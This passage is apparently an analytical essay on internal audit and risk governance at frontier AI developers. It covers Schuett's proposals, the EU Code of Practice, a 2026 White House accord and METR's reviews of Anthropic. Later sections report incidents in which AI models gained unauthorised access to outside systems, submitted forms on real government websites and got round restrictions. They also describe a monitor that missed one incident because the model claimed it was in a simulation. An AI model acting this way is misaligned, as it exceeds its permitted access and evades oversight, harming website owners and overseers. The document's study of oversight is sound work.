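- A model can develop dangerous capabilities that its developer did not expect and may not discover until after release.
- It is hard to prevent a released model from causing harm, partly because users find ways round its safeguards.
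- Models spread quickly. Some developers publish them, others reproduce them, and thieves may steal them.
- The risks are hard to assess, because many have no precedent and the methods of assessment are immature.
- Developers mostly do not follow established practice in risk governance. From public information, Schuett found no sign that they had a board risk committee, a chief risk officer or an internal audit function.

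His finding about internal audit is hard to reconcile with his earlier paper, in which he wrote that all the big technology companies seemed to have an internal audit function. The likely explanation is that Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, had auditors who paid little attention to the wider risks of AI. Microsoft's position was similarly unclear three years later. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that the company's safety framework mentions independent internal audit but does not specify whether the auditors judge how well the controls on AI risk work or only check whether staff follow the procedure, a difference that was decisive at HBOS.

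Internal auditors can examine how a company tests a model, though they cannot make the model predictable. The people who build a model often test its capabilities during development, and they have strong incentives to release it soon. Auditors could ask how the company chose its tests and challenge convenient readings of the results. They could also use early results to predict later ones, which would show how far to trust the tests. Auditors with enough technical skill could even examine whether a model can deceive its testers.

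Auditors could also check whether a company keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each published a safety framework committing them to pause development or release if their safeguards were inadequate for a model's capabilities. A pause would be extremely expensive, so the staff involved have a strong incentive to decide that the safeguards are adequate. Schuett proposes that auditors attend the meetings, read the documents and interview the people who made the decision.

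He also suggests that internal audit receive reports from whistleblowers. If an engineer saw signs of danger in a model and their research lead threatened to fire them for speaking up, the engineer could go to someone independent of that manager, and sensitive information would stay inside the company. Schuett acknowledges that internal auditors do not typically do this.

Schuett uses OpenAI to illustrate the value of an informed board. In November 2023 its directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and some of them then had to resign after protests inside and outside the company. They reportedly felt that Altman had withheld important information and lied to them. Schuett admits that nobody can tell what an internal audit function would have changed. The episode is also awkward for his argument because the directors had the formal power to dismiss Altman but could not sustain the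 decision. An auditor's report might have strengthened their case without giving them enough support to uphold it.

Schuett names three limits of internal audit. One is friction, since auditors take up people's time and can delay a release. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4, and he thinks an internal audit could have added weeks or months. He argues that such delays may benefit the company too, and notes that Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. The example is weak because an auditor who examines risk management would not necessarily have caught those mistakes.

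Senior managers can also capture the auditors by finding informal ways to influence people who are independent on paper. To counter this, Schuett proposes adding outside auditors, red teams and ethics boards. The model's benefits also depend on the people in these roles, few of whom know both AI and internal audit. He suggests that companies train some auditors in AI and some AI governance experts in auditing.

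Schuett concludes that these limits do not outweigh the benefits, though he does not estimate either. His conclusion is most plausible for friction, because finding a serious flaw is worth a delay of a few weeks. Capture is more worrying because a captured auditor reassures the board, which then stops asking questions, and this does more damage than having no auditor. He does not expect goodwill to be enough, and thinks that regulation will eventually be necessary and may have to require internal audit.

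### How others have taken it up

Experts in the field support the idea, at least in principle. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), by Schuett and colleagues, surveyed people at AI labs, universities and civil society organisations on how far they agreed with a list of practices, on a scale from -2 to 2. Internal audit scored an average of 1.29, a chief risk officer 1.38 and a board risk committee 1.39, compared with 1.90 for assessing risks before releasing a model. Respondents may have found it easier to endorse testing a model than creating a new department, and their approval is not evidence that either works.

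*Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (2023) assigns the three lines to the developers, the risk management department and internal audit, much as Schuett does. It adds that the board's audit committee, which is outside the three lines, should examine whether the arrangement works, with an external auditor's help if necessary. Schuett had left this examination to the third line.

Schuett's second paper left open how a developer should set up an internal audit function and what its auditors would do day to day. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) addresses both questions. It also describes the gap that internal audit would have to fill. Three years after Schuett's first paper, assurance at frontier AI developers was still largely confined to narrow technical matters.

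## What AI companies have been asked to adopt since, and what can be seen of it

By then the European Union had already asked developers for something broader in its *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which explains how companies can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act and includes a chapter on the safety and security of the most capable models. Signing is optional, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that a company may show that it complies with the Act in other ways. The Act's rules for these models took effect in August 2025, and enforcement began a year later.

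Commitment 8 of that chapter concerns responsibility for *systemic risk*, meaning large-scale harm from highly capable models. Signatories must define four responsibilities, which match the three lines and the board closely:

| Responsibility in the Code | What the holder does | Place in the three-lines model |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Oversees how the company assesses and reduces systemic risk | Board, usually through a committee |
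| Ownership | Manages the risks and the response to serious incidents | First line, such as the heads of research and product |
| Support and monitoring | Helps the owners and checks their work | Second line, such as a chief risk officer |
| Assurance | Tells the board whether the whole process is adequate | Third line, with external assurance where appropriate |

These are nearly the roles that Schuett assigned in 2022. Signatories must also give the people in these roles enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a healthy risk culture.

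The Code describes one way to meet the requirement, in which the executive in charge of support and monitoring must not also run research or product development. This is stricter than the Institute of Internal Auditors' 2020 model, which lets an organisation combine the first two lines. But separating the two jobs does not give the second-line executive the authority to stop anything. HBOS might well have passed the test, because Group Risk was a central team outside the lending divisions.

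The Code leaves the third line mostly to the company. It lists internal auditors among those who can provide assurance, but only if the company has them. The model arrangement makes someone such as a head of internal audit responsible for assurance, supported by an internal audit function "or equivalent". A company without internal auditors can therefore still comply if it can show that someone else does their work and reports to the board. The company also chooses who does this work, how often they check and what they may see.

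### Four choices in setting up an audit

Francesca Gomez and colleagues assess those choices in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, which they wrote partly to help companies carry out Commitment 8. Their ratings of the options are judgements based on auditing standards and cases from other industries, rather than on results from AI companies that have tried them.

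A company must first decide what its auditors will examine. An audit of the model itself checks, for example, whether tests for dangerous capabilities reflect how the model really behaves. This provides the most direct evidence, but it needs scarce specialists, can delay a release and goes out of date quickly as users find new ways round the safeguards. It also doesn't test whether someone could steal the model. An audit of the surrounding systems covers access controls, monitoring and incident response. Ordinary IT auditors can do much of it, and the findings last longer. They show whether the company would notice someone getting round a safeguard, but not how often people succeed.

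Auditing the governance is cheapest. The auditors find out who can approve a release, what information those people receive and whether the company follows its own safety policy. The danger is that everything can look sound on paper when it isn't in practice. Gomez and colleagues cite Equifax, the American credit agency, which had risk registers and incident policies but had not patched a known weakness before its huge data breach in 2017. PwC's endorsement of the structure at HBOS had much the same limitation. Auditing all three levels costs the most, but each audit can expose what another has missed.

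The next choice is who does the auditing. In-house auditors know the company and can see secret material without it being shared outside, but outsiders may doubt that the company can audit itself impartially. Auditors recruited from the safety team bring expertise, but would need a cooling-off period to avoid auditing controls they helped design. An outside firm looks more independent and can start sooner, but it knows less about the company, must be given sensitive information and may also sell the company consultancy services. The British bank Monzo began with a fully outsourced audit function in 2018 and had brought most of it in-house by 2024.

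Gomez and colleagues prefer a mixture, in which a permanent head of internal audit chooses what to audit and brings in specialists. Internal staff can keep the most sensitive material. This seems sensible for a lab with few auditors, but it adds another boundary where each side can assume the other has done the check.

Deciding how often to audit is harder for AI companies than for banks. Organisations typically audit their high-risk areas once a year, but the leading developers were releasing major models about every 110 days, so about three could come out between annual audits. Quarterly audits would keep up better but take staff away from safety work, so Gomez and colleagues would reserve more frequent audits for the riskiest areas and for the period after an incident. A rapid review takes six to eight weeks and gives only limited assurance. Software can check some controls continuously,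 though someone must also check that the software works.

The last choice is how much access auditors get. Organisation charts and policies are fairly safe to share, but they show only what the company intends. Written procedures show how the controls should work, and interviews and incident records show whether staff follow them. To verify the technical controls, auditors may need system logs, test results or even the *model weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model. Sharing the weights is riskier, because someone who stole them could run the model without its safeguards.

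Companies can reduce that danger without refusing access. OpenAI, for example, let the evaluator Apollo Research inspect some models' written reasoning for a limited time and at a limited rate. If a company still withholds what the auditors need, Gomez and colleagues want the auditors to offer only limited assurance and explain why.

### The White House accord

The American government has asked for less than the EU but wants it sooner. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Microsoft, whose safety framework mentions independent internal audit, did not sign.

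The accord contained four commitments and no dates. On 3 December the companies agreed dates with the Super Intelligence Force, the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists five steps. The last column below places each of them in the three-lines model, which the accord does not use:

| Deadline | Step | Which line it fills |
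|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Second, if the team is separate from the developers; otherwise first |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | None; this is external assurance |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | First, which runs the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | First and second, since the second usually sets standards and the first applies them |
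| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene an independent committee of the board to check compliance | None; this is the board |

None of the steps requires internal audit. A company could outsource internal audit to its external auditor, giving the auditor a permanent role and direct access to the board. But *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) describes the auditor's job as monitoring the safety of the models, a much narrower task. An auditor who only tests models would not find out whether managers ignored the results.

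The timetable also weakens the board's position. As Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline for finishing. If a company hired one on the last day of December and asked for a rapid review, the findings would arrive in mid-February at the earliest, but the board committee is supposed to meet by the end of January. Unless the company hires its auditor earlier, its directors will be reviewing compliance mainly on the word of the managers who are meant to comply.

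The accord is voluntary and has no penalties for missing a deadline, though Trump has called it "morally binding". At a meeting in October, the task force gave itself 120 days to settle how the government should handle the technology, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. It discussed no new laws or rules at the meeting. One of its leaders is building a system through which companies would warn the government early about breaches, hacks and similar problems. This could bring incidents to light, but only those the companies have noticed.

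### What the companies disclose

Companies disclose more about their tests and safeguards than about who checks the people running them. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 gives one of the clearer accounts of roles. A Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, reviews the evidence on dangerous capabilities and advises senior management. A board committee oversees the process. The advisory group does second-line work, but its independence depends on its members' other responsibilities.

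Several developers also publish security certificates and use outside evaluators, including Apollo Research for deceptive behaviour and the firm Irregular for hacking ability. All of this is external assurance on particular technical questions, but Gomez and colleagues found little evidence in 2025 that anyone was checking whether the companies kept to their own safety frameworks.

Anthropic has published an unusual amount about its controls, partly because some of them failed. In the summer of 2026 it disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems during cybersecurity tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that it had relied largely on a single safeguard, the configuration of the test environment. It had been monitoring its internal coding agents, but for most evaluations it automatically reviewed only a sample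 of the records afterwards. The biggest gap was in evaluations run by outside partners.

An assurance map might have exposed this gap before the incidents if it had separate rows for everyday internal use, in-house evaluations and partners' evaluations. Those rows would have shown that each was checked less than the one before. A single row for "monitoring of AI agents" would have looked well covered, because the company did monitor agents.

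The same post reports that automated monitors flagged flawed training environments (the tasks on which a model practises), but human reviewers sometimes dismissed the warnings as false alarms, so the flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Anthropic has since been tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning. The post describes many such fixes by engineers and safety staff, but does not mention internal audit.

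Anthropic publishes a *Risk Report* every three to six months. The August 2026 edition covers review before internal deployment and the monitoring of internal use. Its assessment of the risk from misaligned models, those that act against their developers' intentions, includes a review by Claude, Anthropic's own model. That review may catch errors in the argument, but it is not independent assurance, because the question is whether Anthropic's models can be trusted.

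### METR as an outside checker

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports several times. Its reviews show what an outside checker can add and how much that depends on the terms of access.

In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed the February report's section on whether Anthropic's models could automate research and development. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophe was very low. METR found the report's case for this inadequate, and agreed with the conclusion only because of evidence from elsewhere, including its own tests. A survey of how staff used the model had a small sample and badly framed questions, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". In the Treasury's terms, this is close to a green rating next to a "no" for assurance.

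METR did its later work on very different terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is a fairly light METR review based only on Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

METR had far more access for a second project. Its staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models for the work. METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which matters because faster progress leaves less time to find and fix dangers. It estimated that the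 company's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, and it had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Readers therefore know roughly where evidence is missing, but they cannot check the reasoning.

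The project with the most access thus produced the report with the most missing evidence, a trade-off that Gomez and colleagues predict. The lighter review, by Jurkovic and colleagues, was published in full, but they had seen only Anthropic's own account of the risk, so its completeness is not a reason to prefer it.

Access also let METR compare the private and public versions of Anthropic's August report. The public version stated that AI had not yet doubled the speed of the company's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain, giving a central estimate just below two and calling a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July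 was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Only someone who could read both versions could have noticed that the public one left out some of the doubt, much as bad news at UBS was weakened before it reached the board.

An outside check can also lead a company to search its own records more thoroughly. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 records for cases like the summer's incidents and found three. While collecting records for METR's investigation in August, it found a batch that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records and found no further case as serious.

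METR still does not serve as the third line, because it examines particular questions under agreements that require Anthropic's consent. An internal auditor could give the board an unredacted report of all the evidence, but the public would probably never see it.

### One row of a map for an AI company

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes a risk to which the Treasury's table can be applied. In the reported cases, Claude submitted a form on a real website when it should not have, or got round restrictions on what it could reach, during tests or internal use. Some of the sites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal, informed the agencies and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

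The row below is an illustration compiled from public documents; Anthropic has not published such a map. "Insufficient information" means that the documents do not settle the point, not that the check is absent.

| | An AI agent acts on outside websites without authorisation |
|---|---|
| Controls | Isolated test environments; explicit limits in the agent's instructions; software that blocks suspicious actions and alerts a person; suspension of live internet access in internal evaluations |
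| First line | Automated monitoring of internal agents; searches of past records; incident reports |
| Second line | Testing before release and review before internal deployment, but insufficient information on whether the reviewers are independent of the developers |
| Third line: internal audit | Insufficient information |
| External assurance | METR's review of the August report's section on misalignment; METR's investigation of the earlier cybersecurity incidents |
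| Control rating | Insufficient information |
| Assurance sufficient? | No, on the public evidence |
| Improvement action | Have people who do not run the monitoring test whether it covers every internal agent and outside evaluator, and report the results to the board |

Anthropic has strengthened controls that clearly had weaknesses, but an amber rating would suggest that someone has measured what weaknesses remain. Most of the evidence on the new controls comes from the company itself. In Anthropic's own test, its new blocking software reliably caught the summer's incidents. This is encouraging, but engineers who know what went wrong last time can design software to catch exactly that, and the next incident may be different.

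A second kind of monitor, which reads the records afterwards, including the model's written reasoning, did worse. It would have missed the most worrying of the incidents because the model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and the monitor treated this as true. If the second line and the auditors also relied on that monitor's reports, three entries in the row would have the same weakness.

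The external entries are also weaker than they look, because neither tests the current controls. METR agreed to investigate the cybersecurity incidents in September, before Anthropic published the October cases, and the misalignment review relied on a document from August.

Someone inside Anthropic could probably replace several of the "insufficient information" entries in an afternoon. The company's directors are entitled to ask for the completed entries, and the one on internal audit would be the most useful. Comparing this row with another company's could mislead outsiders, because a developer that had never searched its records would have fewer incidents to report and could look better for that reason alone.
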